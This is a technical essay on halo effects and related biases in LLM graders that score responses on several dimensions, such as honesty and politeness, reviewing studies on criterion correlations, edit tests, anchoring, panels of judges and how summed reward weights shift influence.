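Let true honesty and true politeness each have a variance of 1 and correlate at 0.3. Now suppose the grader forms an overall impression of each response, also with a variance of 1 and unrelated to either quality, and adds it to both scores. The impression adds 1 to the covariance of the scores and 1 to the variance of each, so their correlation is

(0.3 + 1) / (1 + 1) = 0.65

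More generally, if the true correlation is ρ, the shared impression has variance h, and each score also contains independent random error with variance e, the observed correlation is

r = (ρ + h) / (1 + h + e)

The table gives a few cases.

| True correlation (ρ) | Shared impression (h) | Random error (e) | Observed correlation (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0 | 0 | 0.65 |
| 0.30 | 1 | 0 | 0.65 |
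| 0 | 1.86 | 0 | 0.65 |
| 0.30 | 1 | 1 | 0.43 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 1 | 0.15 |

A correlation of 0.65 can occur with no halo, with a lot of halo, or when the two qualities are unrelated. Random error also hides halo. The grader in the fourth row has as much halo as the one in the second, but its random error makes its scores look more independent. If a developer calls that grader repeatedly and averages the results, the random error shrinks and the correlation rises back towards 0.65.

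Low correlations don't prove that a grader distinguishes the dimensions either. In *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026), a panel of five AI graders scored the output of agent teams on six dimensions. Correlations between the panel's average scores on different dimensions ranged from −0.16 to 0.21, so AI graders don't always give similar marks on everything. But three of the dimensions were supposed to measure clarity of writing and the other three usefulness, and even within these groups no correlation exceeded 0.21. With 86 observations, chance alone often produces correlations of up to about 0.2 in either direction. The results could therefore mean that the six dimensions captured distinct qualities or that the scores were mostly noise.

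Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, shows how hard it is to separate the grader from the responses when all the data come from one grader with one prompt. Zhu constructed short answers to science questions, each with a checklist of ten claims, and so knew the right verdict on every claim. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded them, and 180 answers had usable verdicts. Zhu computed KR-20, a standard coefficient that rises as the verdicts on different checklist items agree more about which answers are better. KR-20 was 0.522 for the grader's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones. A perfect grader would have had practically the same value, so the 0.522 can't be read as a property of this grader.

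The match was partly luck. The grader got 4.7% of the verdicts wrong, and independent errors at that rate would have lowered KR-20 to about 0.47. Its actual errors clustered within responses and within questions, which pushed KR-20 back up. In simulations with the same error rate, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the responses differed in quality.

Zhu recommends also computing any such statistic on correct labels and reporting the two values together. Dimensions like politeness have no correct labels, so human ratings have to stand in. A more direct test, similar to what Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, is to edit one quality of a response and see which scores change.

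### Five criteria on Arena-Hard Auto

*When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that graders fail to keep criteria separate. It studies Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user requests in which an AI grader compares each model's response with one from a fixed baseline model.

Their grader compared two responses on five criteria (correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style), using a five-step scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". In the same call, it then considered how much each criterion should count for the task and gave an overall verdict. The prompt included an instruction not to mix criteria. Four models, all old by 2026, served as graders: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5-Turbo, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-32B.

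The rank correlations between most pairs of criteria were above 0.93 when averaged over the four graders. A rank correlation measures how similarly two sets of scores order the same things, with 1 meaning identical orders. Feuer and colleagues call these high correlations factor collapse and conclude that supposedly distinct criteria behave interchangeably.

The rubric accounts for some of the overlap. Its definition of correctness includes following every instruction in the request, even those about style and formatting. It also includes a statement that short answers typically score higher on both correctness and conciseness. Even a grader that followed the rubric perfectly would therefore give correlated scores.

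It also matters a great deal what the scores order. They could be single responses, or they could be whole models, each with its average over 500 requests. Feuer and colleagues don't specify which they used for these correlations, but their other measures suggest models. One of these, the heterotrait-monotrait ratio, is

HTMT = (average correlation between questions on different criteria) / √(average correlation within criterion 1 × average correlation within criterion 2)

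The ratio uses the absolute value of every correlation. A ratio near 1 means that scores on two different criteria correlate about as strongly as scores on the same criterion do, and researchers usually want it below 0.85. Correlating the scores on two questions requires several scores for each question, which this benchmark gets by varying the model.

Averages over many responses can correlate strongly without any halo. Suppose models differ in average accuracy and average clarity, with a variance of 1 for each and a correlation of 0.95 between them. Each model's responses vary around its averages with a variance of 4, and here the two qualities correlate at only 0.1. Across single responses, the correlation is

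(0.95 + 0.1 × 4) / (1 + 4) = 0.27

Averaging over 500 responses divides the second part of both sums by 500, which gives

(0.95 + 0.4/500) / (1 + 4/500) = 0.94

A perfect grader would report both numbers. A correlation of 0.95 between models is plausible here because the first set of models ranged from OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, to GPT-4. In a set that wide, models that give more correct answers will usually give more complete ones too.

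Their second measure, schematic adherence, concerns single verdicts. It tests how well a grader's five criterion scores predict its own overall verdict. Feuer and colleagues fitted the regression

overall = β₀ + β₁f₁ + … + β₅f₅ + error

where f₁ to f₅ are the criterion scores. They also fitted a version with squares and products of the scores, so that criteria could interact. The unexplained share is the part of the variance in overall verdicts that even the better of the two regressions couldn't predict.

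| Grader | Explained by a weighted sum | Unexplained by either regression |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.3% | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 51.8% | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 45.9% | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 36.9–37.6% | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 26.0% | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 6.8–10.1% | 87.4–90.5% |

Part of the unexplained variance may be legitimate. The prompt asked the grader to adapt the weights to the task, but the regression uses the same weights for every request. A grader that counted style heavily for a poem and hardly at all for a proof would therefore look inconsistent even though it had followed its instructions. DeepSeek also failed to return usable criterion verdicts in 13% to 17% of cases on the first two sets of models, so trouble with the format may have added to its unexplained variance.

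The two findings are hard to reconcile if both describe single verdicts. If five criteria had equal averages and equal spread and all correlated with each other at 0.93, their plain average would explain about 94% of the variance in the overall verdicts, even if the grader based each verdict on just one criterion picked at random. Changing weights could therefore leave at most about 6% unexplained, but the lowest unexplained share in the table is 26%. Either the overall verdicts depended on much that the criterion scores didn't capture, such as chance, or the high correlations hold only for averages over many responses, or both.

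Feuer and colleagues also regressed the benchmark's final rankings on the criteria and found that the criteria explained almost all of the variation. They see this as a sign that rankings hide disagreement in the underlying verdicts, which is plausible. But none of their sets had more than 12 models, and the version of the regression that includes squares and products of the criteria has 21 coefficients. If each model is one observation, that version would fit perfectly whatever the criteria measured.

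Finally, Feuer and colleagues tested whether scoring all criteria in one call had caused the problem. In separate runs, the grader judged only correctness, only conciseness or only style. The scores changed a lot, but the models' ranking stayed largely the same. The researchers conclude that their findings don't come from scoring everything at once. That is true of the rankings, but they didn't report whether the correlations between criteria fell. If some models really are better on every criterion, their ranking should stay similar whether or not separate calls reduce halo.

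Given these results, a benchmark claim that one model is more correct but less complete than another deserves little weight with these models and this rubric. The results are less informative about training, where the grader usually compares responses that a single policy wrote to a single prompt. As Zhu notes, using the same benchmark for all four graders allows a fair comparison between them, though a grader whose errors cluster can look more consistent than a better one.

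### What human ratings look like

People's scores on separate dimensions also correlate, sometimes as strongly as AI graders' scores do. The HelpSteer2 collection, on which recent graders matched human ratings poorly, has 21,362 assistant replies with human scores from 0 to 4 on five attributes. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, had at least three people rate each reply, then discarded about half of the ratings in several rounds of quality control. The table gives each attribute's correlation with helpfulness across individual replies, in HelpSteer2 and in the older HelpSteer collection, where one person rated each reply. Agreement in the table is weighted kappa between pairs of annotators.

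| Attribute | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 | Agreement between annotators, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.55 |

The correlation of 0.94 between helpfulness and correctness is about as high as those that Feuer and colleagues call factor collapse, although no AI grader was involved. Wang, Dong and colleagues say the correlation rose from 0.85 because the models had improved. Nearly all the newer replies were coherent, with an average coherence score of 3.64 out of 4, so helpfulness depended largely on correctness. Using more annotators per reply probably also raised the correlation, since averaging their scores reduces random error.

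Some of the 0.94 may still be halo. The final agreement between two annotators was 0.79 on each of the two attributes. By a standard formula, the average of three such ratings has a reliability of

3 × 0.79 / (1 + 2 × 0.79) = 0.92

If an annotator's errors on the two attributes were independent, the averages couldn't correlate above about 0.92, even if true helpfulness and true correctness were identical. The observed figure is a little higher, so some errors seem to have affected both scores. The calculation is rough because weighted kappa only approximates the kind of agreement that the formula needs. An annotator who overlooks a false statement will overrate the reply on both attributes, so shared errors can arise without a vague good impression. Checking the facts would help with that kind of error, but asking the two questions separately wouldn't.

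The low figure for verbosity doesn't rule out a halo effect, because someone who likes a reply has no reason to rate it as more verbose. Politeness is a merit, so its score may be more prone to the effect.

A correlation of 0.9 between an AI grader's helpfulness and correctness scores is therefore in line with what careful human annotators produce. A developer who wants the two scores to carry different information has to define the dimensions so that they don't overlap, for example by telling the helpfulness grader to assume that every claim is true.

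### An audit of essay graders

Having many graders score the same texts helps tell halo from real quality, because you can compare each grader's marks with the others'. Sunkavalli (2026) did this with student essays in *LLM Judges as Raters*. Sunkavalli pre-registered the study, fixing the hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data.

Twelve models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen scored 977 Portuguese essays written for practice for ENEM, a national Brazilian exam. Each grader gave five scores per essay, one for each competency in the official rubric, in a single call, and did this three times. A statistical model called a many-facet Rasch model then predicted every score. It assumes that

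ln(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − α − δ − ρ − τₖ

where Pₖ is the probability that the essay gets the mark k and Pₖ₋₁ the probability of the next mark down. θ is the quality of the essay, α the severity of the grader, δ the difficulty of the competency, ρ an adjustment for the run, and τₖ the difficulty of reaching mark k.

A residual is the actual score minus the predicted one. Suppose the model predicts that a grader will give an essay 120 points for grammar and 120 for argument, but the grader gives 160 for both. Both residuals are then +40. If a grader's residuals on different competencies consistently rise and fall together, the grader probably favors some essays overall and disfavors others. Sunkavalli measures halo as the average correlation between these residuals.

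The raw correlations between competencies ranged from 0.48 to 0.79, depending on the grader. The residual correlations averaged 0.26 but differed widely between graders. Most of the raw correlation therefore isn't evidence of halo, because good writers tend to be good at several things.

| Grader | Residual correlation |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 | 0.15 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.16 |
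| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 | 0.22 |
| Nova Lite | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Nova Pro and Qwen3 32B | 0.38 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 0.49 |

Newer model versions didn't consistently show less halo. It fell by more than half from Llama 3.3 to Llama 4, but nearly doubled from Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite.

The method detects a grader's impression of an essay only when it differs from the other graders' impressions. If all twelve graders overrate the same essay for the same reason, the model includes their shared error in its estimate of the essay's quality, and the error doesn't appear in the residuals.

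#### A comparison with people that reversed

Sunkavalli planned to compare the AI graders' halo with that of trained human raters. No suitable human data existed for the Portuguese essays, so the comparison used two sets of English essays, each scored by two trained people on several traits. The human residual correlations were between 0.00 and 0.07 on one set, 0.26 on the other, and 0.15 when pooled. The AI graders' average of 0.26 on the Portuguese essays exceeded the pooled human value by 0.116, just above the 0.10 margin set in the plan.

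This comparison mixed two languages and two rubrics. So Sunkavalli had eleven of the AI graders score the English essays on the same traits as the human raters, and fitted one model to all the scores on each set.

| Essay set | Human raters, modelled alone | Human raters, modelled with AI graders | AI graders, range (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.00–0.07 | 0.36 and 0.47 | 0.07–0.36 (0.19) |
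| Set 8 | 0.26 | 0.53 and 0.59 | 0.27–0.58 (0.37) |

With the changed model, the human raters had more halo than nearly all of the AI graders, and on neither set did any AI grader have more than the person with the most halo. The change of model alone raised the human raters' figures from almost nothing to about 0.4 on the first set, since their scores were the same as before.

A likely reason is how the model estimates an essay's quality. If the estimate behaves roughly like an average over raters, half of each person's private impression counts as quality and drops out of the residuals when there are two raters, but only a thirteenth does when there are thirteen. Eleven of the thirteen were AI graders, so any impression they shared would also have counted mostly as quality, which biases the comparison in their favor. Sunkavalli began this check after an independent reviewer objected to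 the first comparison, and regards the question as unresolved. Neither result supports a claim that AI graders have more or less halo than people.

#### One call for each competency

The most useful result for a developer is Sunkavalli's test of separate calls. The six cheapest graders scored 125 of the Portuguese essays again, with one call for each competency. The median residual correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six graders improved. The test was small and wasn't part of the registered plan, but roughly halving the correlation is a large effect for a simple change. Rao and Callison-Burch also made separate calls their main method, citing research on halo in human ratings that goes back to 1920.

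Some of the reduction may come from noise, because random errors in separate calls are independent. Independent error lowers correlations without making any score more accurate, as the formula for the shared impression shows. Sunkavalli's result concerns the correlations and doesn't show whether the separate scores came closer to human ones. Rao and Callison-Burch found that asking about one criterion at a time hardly changed accuracy. The two results are compatible, because separate calls can make the scores more distinct while leaving each about as accurate as before.

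Separate calls also can't remove halo completely, because the grader reads the whole essay in each of the five calls and can form the same impression every time. Telling the grader what to ignore, as Wiliński and colleagues do in their prompts, might reduce the remaining halo, but none of these studies tested whether it does.

All of this concerns student essays, and assistant replies may behave differently. The essays came from many writers of very different ability. During training, the grader often compares replies that one policy wrote to the same prompt, which resemble one another much more. Suppose the variance of true honesty and true politeness falls from 1 to 0.25 while the impression keeps its variance of 1. The observed correlation rises from 0.65 to

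(0.3 × 0.25 + 1) / (0.25 + 1) = 0.86

so the scores would consist mostly of halo. If similar replies also make similar impressions, the variance of the impression shrinks too, and the increase is smaller or absent. Which of these happens is a question for measurement, and the essay data can't answer it. The measurement needn't be expensive, though. Sunkavalli's whole study made 110,571 calls and cost about $460.

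### A different model for each dimension

If halo comes from one grader's impression of a reply, a developer might use a different model to score each dimension. The honesty grader's impression then couldn't directly affect the politeness score. Whether this works depends on how similar the models' impressions are.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured something close to this. Nine models from seven companies, among them GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each of the 1,000 pairs, and an answer counted as wrong if it differed from the most common human label. The models' errors correlated at 0.39 on average. A formula from survey statistics converts this into an effective number of independent votes:

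n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

where k is the number of graders and φ the average correlation between their errors. Adding more graders with the same correlation could never raise n above 1/φ, or about 2.6. If the nine had made their errors independently, a majority vote should have been right about 94% of the time. It was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model managed 71.8%.

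Choosing models from different companies helped little. Errors correlated at about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families, and Claude and Gemini had the most correlated errors of any pair, at 0.60. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46. On RewardBench, where the task was to pick the better of two responses, the effective number was 2.0. The panel's accuracy there was 92.7%, lower than the best single model's 95.5%.

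Kohli studied how often different models make the same mistake on the same question, so the figure of 0.39 doesn't directly apply to graders that answer different questions about a response. As an illustration, however, it can go into the earlier example. One grader produces both scores, with a true correlation of 0.3 and an impression of variance 1, and the scores correlate at 0.65. With two graders whose impressions correlate at 0.39, the result is

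(0.3 + 0.39) / 2 ≈ 0.35

If the impressions were completely independent, the correlation would be 0.15, below the true value because each impression would then act as random error. In this example, using two models lowers the correlation a lot, even though the models share many errors.

Yet each score is as inaccurate as before, because half of its variance still comes from an impression unrelated to the dimension. A veto on honesty would go wrong just as often, because it uses only the honesty score. An unweighted sum of the two scores would improve somewhat, because the impressions partly cancel, which reduces their contribution to its variance from 4 to about 2.8.

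Splitting the work also has a drawback, because graders differ in severity. On the Portuguese essays, Sunkavalli found a gap of 219 points out of 1,000 between the most lenient grader and the harshest. A constant difference in severity cancels out when training compares responses to the same prompt, but it would distort any fixed threshold. If a developer can test several models against human ratings, choosing the most accurate one for each dimension makes more sense than choosing different ones just for variety, and the same model may well be the most accurate on more than one dimension.

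## Whether a change in one dimension alters the scores for others

An experiment can separate halo effects from real differences between replies, which correlations between scores can't do. A researcher changes one quality of a reply, leaves the rest alone, and has the grader score both versions on every dimension. If the score for an unchanged quality moves, the grader has made an error.

For example, you could reword the blunt reply about the Great Wall in a friendlier tone and keep all its facts. Its politeness score should rise from 3, and its honesty score should stay at 9. If the honesty score rises too, tone is affecting the grader's honesty score. You could also correct the false claim in the polite reply without changing its tone, which should raise its honesty score and leave its politeness score at 9.

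Each score also has to change when the quality it measures changes. If a grader gave every reply a 7 for honesty, tone would never affect that score, but the score would be useless for telling honest replies from dishonest ones.

### Eighteen edits to short texts

Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) ran an early experiment of this kind in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* They had noticed that GPT-3.5's scores for one aspect of a summary could match human scores for a different aspect better than human scores for the same aspect. Vague definitions might have been the cause, so they read about 300 papers and wrote careful definitions of 11 aspects. Some aspects include others. For example, readability includes fluency, which includes grammaticality.

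They then designed 18 kinds of edit, each meant to damage one aspect and any broader aspect that includes it. One original text summarises a chat in which Josh can't decide which tablet to buy. Brian tells him other brands are better than Apple and a Samsung would be cheaper. In the "conflicting fact" version, Brian calls Apple the best brand and advises Josh against Samsung. The edited summary contradicts the chat, but every sentence is still grammatical.

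The researchers applied all 18 edits to 1,000 summaries, paraphrases and descriptions of data. GPT-4 had written or improved most of the originals, and GPT-3.5 gave them about 5 out of 5 on every aspect, so the scores had room to fall. Forty annotators also compared the original and edited versions of four texts. When they had detailed definitions, their majority judgements matched the planned effects in 94.4% of cases.

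The table shows the average drop in GPT-3.5's scores for five of the edits. Each edit's bold figure is for the aspect it targeted. Non-hallucination means adding nothing that the source can't confirm, and informativeness means covering what the source contains.

| Edit | Grammaticality | Coherence | Non-contradiction | Non-hallucination | Informativeness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | **3.65** | 1.16 | 1.22 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 1.70 |
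| Conflicting facts | 2.78 | 2.91 | **3.68** | 3.41 | 2.52 | 3.09 |
| Unsupported details added | 0.41 | 0.22 | 1.18 | **2.17** | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| Sentences swapped | 0.17 | **0.15** | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Sentence deleted | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.05 | −0.02 | **0.11** | 0.10 |

Conflicting facts lowered the grammaticality score by 2.78 points, almost as much as wrong verb forms did (2.97). Misspelled words lowered the non-contradiction score by 1.22 points, although they didn't change what the text claimed. Some of the other drops are justified, since a summary with a wrong fact also conveys less of its source.

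Conflicting facts greatly reduced GPT-3.5's score for overall quality, and its scores for unrelated aspects fell nearly as far. Unsupported details hardly affected its scores for overall quality, grammaticality or coherence. A halo effect, in which a grader's overall impression influences its scores for separate aspects, would explain much of this pattern.

The last two rows show the opposite fault. Putting sentences in the wrong order barely changed the coherence score, and deleting a sentence barely changed the informativeness score, though the annotators thought these edits should matter.

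GPT-4 detected the intended damage more reliably than GPT-3.5, but grammar errors and contradictions affected its scores for unrelated aspects more than they affected GPT-3.5's. Prometheus, a 13-billion-parameter open model trained for grading, hardly distinguished the aspects.

More detailed definitions helped people much more than they helped the graders. The annotators' judgements matched the planned effects in 76.8% of cases when they saw little more than the name of an aspect, and in 94.4% when they saw detailed definitions. GPT-3.5's scores followed nearly the same pattern with all five versions of the definitions. The detailed version made the intended drops larger and the scores on different aspects somewhat less alike, but it didn't reliably reduce the unintended drops. These drops persisted even when the researchers left the criterion blank, so the graders were probably checking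 for contradictions and bad grammar regardless of the prompt. Definitions did matter for non-hallucination, a term that was probably rare in the graders' training data.

These graders date from 2023, and the texts weren't replies to users. The edits also didn't perfectly isolate one dimension. For example, the unsupported details made sentences longer, so the grader may have been partly right to lower the text's simplicity score by 1.10. But it is hard to explain a 2.78-point drop in the grammar score of a grammatical text this way.

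### Small changes in meaning

Reversing what Brian thinks about Apple is a drastic edit, whereas Chen and colleagues tested whether graders detect changes of a few words. Their graders had to judge whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence, much as an honesty grader checks for misplaced confidence.

A claim can go too far in scope, which is the range of cases it covers, or in strength, which is how firmly it commits to them. Suppose a study supports the sentence "The drug may reduce pain in older patients." Changing "older patients" to "patients" widens the scope, while changing "may reduce" to "reduces" increases the strength. A good grader should change its score for both edits, but not for edits that keep the meaning, such as reordering the clauses.

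The researchers tested seven graders, most of them small or cheap models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V4 Flash. They turned each grader's numerical grades into verdicts with a cut-off, which they set separately for each grader so that at least 90% of its verdicts stayed the same after harmless edits. Without this step, a grader that changed its verdict at random would look sensitive.

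| Edit | Type | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Quantifier strengthened ("some" to "all") | Scope | 44.5% |
| Claim extended to a neighbouring domain | Scope | 44.5% |
| Conditions removed | Strength | 37.9% |
| One observation restated as a general fact | Scope | 35.8% |
| Population widened | Scope | 29.9% |
| Intensifier added ("substantially") | Strength | 23.5% |
| Hedge removed ("may") | Strength | 21.0% |
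| Clauses reordered | Harmless | 8.4% |
| More formal wording | Harmless | 5.3% |
| Formatting changed | Harmless | 2.9% |

On average, the graders changed their verdict after 38.3% of scope edits and 26.2% of strength edits, a gap of 12.1 percentage points (range 5.2 to 18.9 when the sentences were resampled). All seven graders changed their verdicts more often after scope edits, although the difference for Llama 4 Scout was only 0.3 points because it missed more than 90% of both kinds. Claude Haiku 4.5 did best but still missed 44% of the changes in meaning.

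The low overall sensitivity is better supported than the division into two axes. Removing conditions counts as a strength edit, but the graders detected it more often than two of the four scope edits. Chen and colleagues also found another grouping of the edits that explained the differences at least as well. The figures probably understate what a grader can detect, because it may have detected some changes without moving its grade past the cut-off.

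#### Tone and confidence

Some results in the table bear indirectly on how an honesty grader responds to tone. For example, rewriting a sentence more formally without changing its facts altered only 5.3% of verdicts. This is encouraging, but the cut-offs guaranteed that harmless edits as a group would seldom change a verdict. Formal wording in a scientific sentence is also very different from warmth or flattery in a chatbot's reply. None of the experiments described here made an assistant's reply more polite while keeping its facts fixed, so they can't show how much politeness would raise an honesty score.

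When removing a hedge makes a claim more confident than the evidence supports, the verdict should change, but the graders changed it only 21.0% of the time. A policy trained on such a grader would often go unpenalized for dropping a "may" that the sentence needs.

#### What agreement with labels can hide

Developers often check a grader by measuring how often it agrees with the labels in a public dataset. Chen and colleagues tested how much agreement is possible without understanding the replies. They trained simple classifiers to predict which of two replies the dataset labelled as better, based on surface features including length, punctuation, the number of digits and hedging words, and short strings of characters.

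They were right for 54.7% of pairs in RM-Bench, 62.4% in both RewardBench and RewardBench 2, and 67.4% in MT-Bench. Guessing would be right for 50%. (HelpSteer2 has ratings of single replies, so the researchers couldn't run this test on it.) A grader that agrees with 67% of the human votes in MT-Bench may therefore be responding to little more than length and style.

In RewardBench, the preferred reply was supposed to be no longer than the rejected one, so that a grader couldn't succeed by favouring long replies. As a result, a grader that always chooses the shorter reply is right 59.7% of the time.

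A grader has to beat this baseline before its agreement with the labels counts as evidence of anything else. The baseline doesn't prove that the labels are bad, because strings of characters carry some meaning and the people who voted in MT-Bench may have preferred longer answers. An edit test avoids much of the problem, because the two versions differ only slightly in length and style.

### Scores that depend on earlier scores

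The edits described so far changed the text. When a grader scores several dimensions in one output, its earlier scores can also anchor later ones, pulling them closer to the earlier values.

Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (*Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, 2024) had GPT-4 score news summaries for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance, in that order. Its coherence and consistency scores had a correlation of 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human experts. The researchers attribute the higher correlation to anchoring, in which earlier scores influence later ones. However, an overall impression of each summary that influenced all its scores would also produce a high correlation, regardless of the scoring order.

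A more direct test of the order, with GPT-3.5-Turbo, moved coherence to different places in the list. Kendall's τ measures agreement with experts here. It is 1 when two sets of scores rank the summaries identically and 0 when the rankings are unrelated.

| Position of coherence in the output | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|
| First | 0.400 |
| Second | 0.391 |
| Third | 0.359 |
| Fourth | 0.368 |

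Coherence scores were less accurate in the later positions, but the drop was at most 0.041, and scores in the fourth position were slightly more accurate than those in the third. The table has no margins of error and covers only one dimension and one old model, so it is only modest evidence that order matters.

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) offers stronger evidence that a number in the prompt can move a score. Eight graders scored each of 20 fixed texts many times on a scale from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt contained only the task, the text and the rubric. In another, it also stated that the text was a revision and gave an attempt number and an earlier score. The researchers picked the earlier score at random from below 4, the mark needed for acceptance, so it was unrelated to the text's quality.

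| Grader | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 |

For every grader except Llama 3.1 8B, the drop was larger than the uncertainty from the choice of texts. Larger models weren't consistently more resistant, since the two most affected graders were among the strongest in the study.

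The exact value of the earlier score sometimes mattered little. GPT-4.1 gave one piece of creative writing 5.00 on average without the extra information, 4.80 when it learned only that the text was a revision, and 4.36 when it also saw an attempt number and an earlier score. The last average was nearly the same whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. For one summary, however, lower earlier scores lowered GPT-4.1's grade further. The earlier score and the attempt number always appeared together, so their effects can't be separated.

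This anchor was a score for an earlier attempt at the same text, so the effect may not carry over to scores for different dimensions. If it does, a low honesty score at the top of the output would lower the helpfulness and politeness scores below it. It is less clear whether a high score would raise them, because the study used only low anchors.

### Checking a grader before training with it

#### Edit tests for each dimension

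A developer can build a small edit test with replies from the policy that is about to be trained. For each dimension, someone edits perhaps 100 replies so that only that dimension changes, and the grader scores both versions on everything. These results are invented:

| Edit | Change in honesty | Change in helpfulness | Change in politeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claim corrected | +4.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
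| Friendlier wording | +1.2 | +0.4 | +3.8 |
| Missing part of the request answered | +0.1 | +2.9 | 0.0 |

The figures on the diagonal should be large and the rest close to zero. Here, the honesty grader notices corrections, but friendlier wording also raises its score by 1.2 points, or almost a third of a point for every point of politeness. If the changes in score have a standard deviation of 1 across the 100 replies, each average has a standard error of

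1 / √100 = 0.1

so the 1.2 is certainly real, while the changes of 0.1 could be chance. It also helps to grade some unedited replies twice. Some verdicts change when a request is merely repeated, as Rao and Callison-Burch found, and a developer could mistake such changes for an effect of the edit.

People have to check the edits, because harmless changes are hard to write. Chen and colleagues had three annotators read all their edited sentences, and only 96 of the 190 supposedly harmless edits were usable. A model asked to lengthen sentences without changing their meaning kept adding phrases such as "as is well known", which makes a claim of its own. Instructions in the prompt didn't stop this, so the researchers added a program that rejected sentences containing such phrases. The annotators also disagreed about edits that added a more precise description of something already mentioned. One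 thought these edits changed the claim, and the other two usually didn't.

#### Order

The surest way to keep earlier scores from affecting later ones is to ask for each score in a separate call, as Stureborg and colleagues recommend. They tested a grader built on their recommendations, but the dataset had only one dimension, so the test couldn't show whether separate calls help. Better evidence comes from Sunkavalli's essays, where separate calls roughly halved halo.

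If separate calls cost too much, a developer can vary the order of the dimensions. With five dimensions, five rotated orders put each one in every position once, so none always comes last. The grader still sees its earlier scores, though, so the scores may influence one another. Stureborg and colleagues changed the order to measure its effect but didn't test random orders as a remedy. In training, it makes sense to use the same order for all replies to a prompt, or to average over several orders. Otherwise one reply could score higher than another partly because its honesty score came first.

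#### Exclusions in the prompt

A prompt can also list what the grader should ignore, as the helpfulness prompt from Wiliński and colleagues does with politeness and tone. The evidence that such instructions help is mixed. Hu and colleagues told their graders to consider only the given criterion, but the improvements were slight and unstable. They also tried having the grader list relevant faults before scoring, having it check and revise its evaluation, and defining other aspects in the prompt. None of these methods consistently helped much.

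Kapetanovic and colleagues tested whether it helps to warn a grader, GPT-4.1, to disregard earlier scores. When GPT-4.1 scored one summary, including the earlier scores lowered its score by 0.43 points without the warning and 0.46 with it. Asking for a step-by-step analysis increased the drop to 0.63. But the warning helped when GPT-4.1 sorted marketing messages into three categories and the prompt gave a wrong label as the earlier verdict. Among cases it otherwise judged correctly, GPT-4.1 switched to the wrong label in 10.2% without the warning and 4.3% with it.

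An exclusion adds little to the cost of a call (the warning used about 6% more tokens), so there is little reason to leave it out. A developer can run the edit test with and without the exclusion to find out whether it works for a particular grader and dimension.

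## What adding the scores does to their weights

Even if edit tests show that a grader's scores for honesty, helpfulness and politeness each mainly reflect the quality they are named after, the developer still has to weight the scores and add them. A score's influence in training depends on its weight, but also on how much it varies between responses and whether it rises and falls with other scores. A weight of 0.6 for honesty and 0.1 for politeness therefore doesn't necessarily give honesty six times the influence. Researchers have proposed corrections for both the variation and the correlation, but these corrections have side effects.

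### Scores that vary more count for more

Training compares responses to the same prompt, so a score affects training only if it differs between those responses. If every response gets a 7 for honesty, honesty adds the same amount to every total, so it has no effect on the comparison, whatever its weight.

Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization*, work this out for a plain sum, and weights are easy to add. Write each score as its average μ plus its standard deviation σ (its typical distance from the average) times a standardised score z, which has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The weighted sum is then

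R = (w₁μ₁ + … + wₙμₙ) + w₁σ₁z₁ + … + wₙσₙzₙ

The part in brackets is the same for every response, so it cancels when training subtracts the average reward. This leaves a sum of standardised scores, with each weight multiplied by the standard deviation of the scores on that dimension. The table shows these multiplied weights for the Great Wall example, using invented standard deviations.

| Dimension | Stated weight | Standard deviation | Weight × standard deviation | Share of the total |
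|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.18 | 25% |
| Helpfulness | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.30 | 41% |
| Politeness | 0.1 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 34% |

Honesty has by far the largest weight but the least influence. This could easily happen with a policy that is already fairly honest but whose tone varies, or with a grader that gives almost every response a 7 or 8 for honesty.

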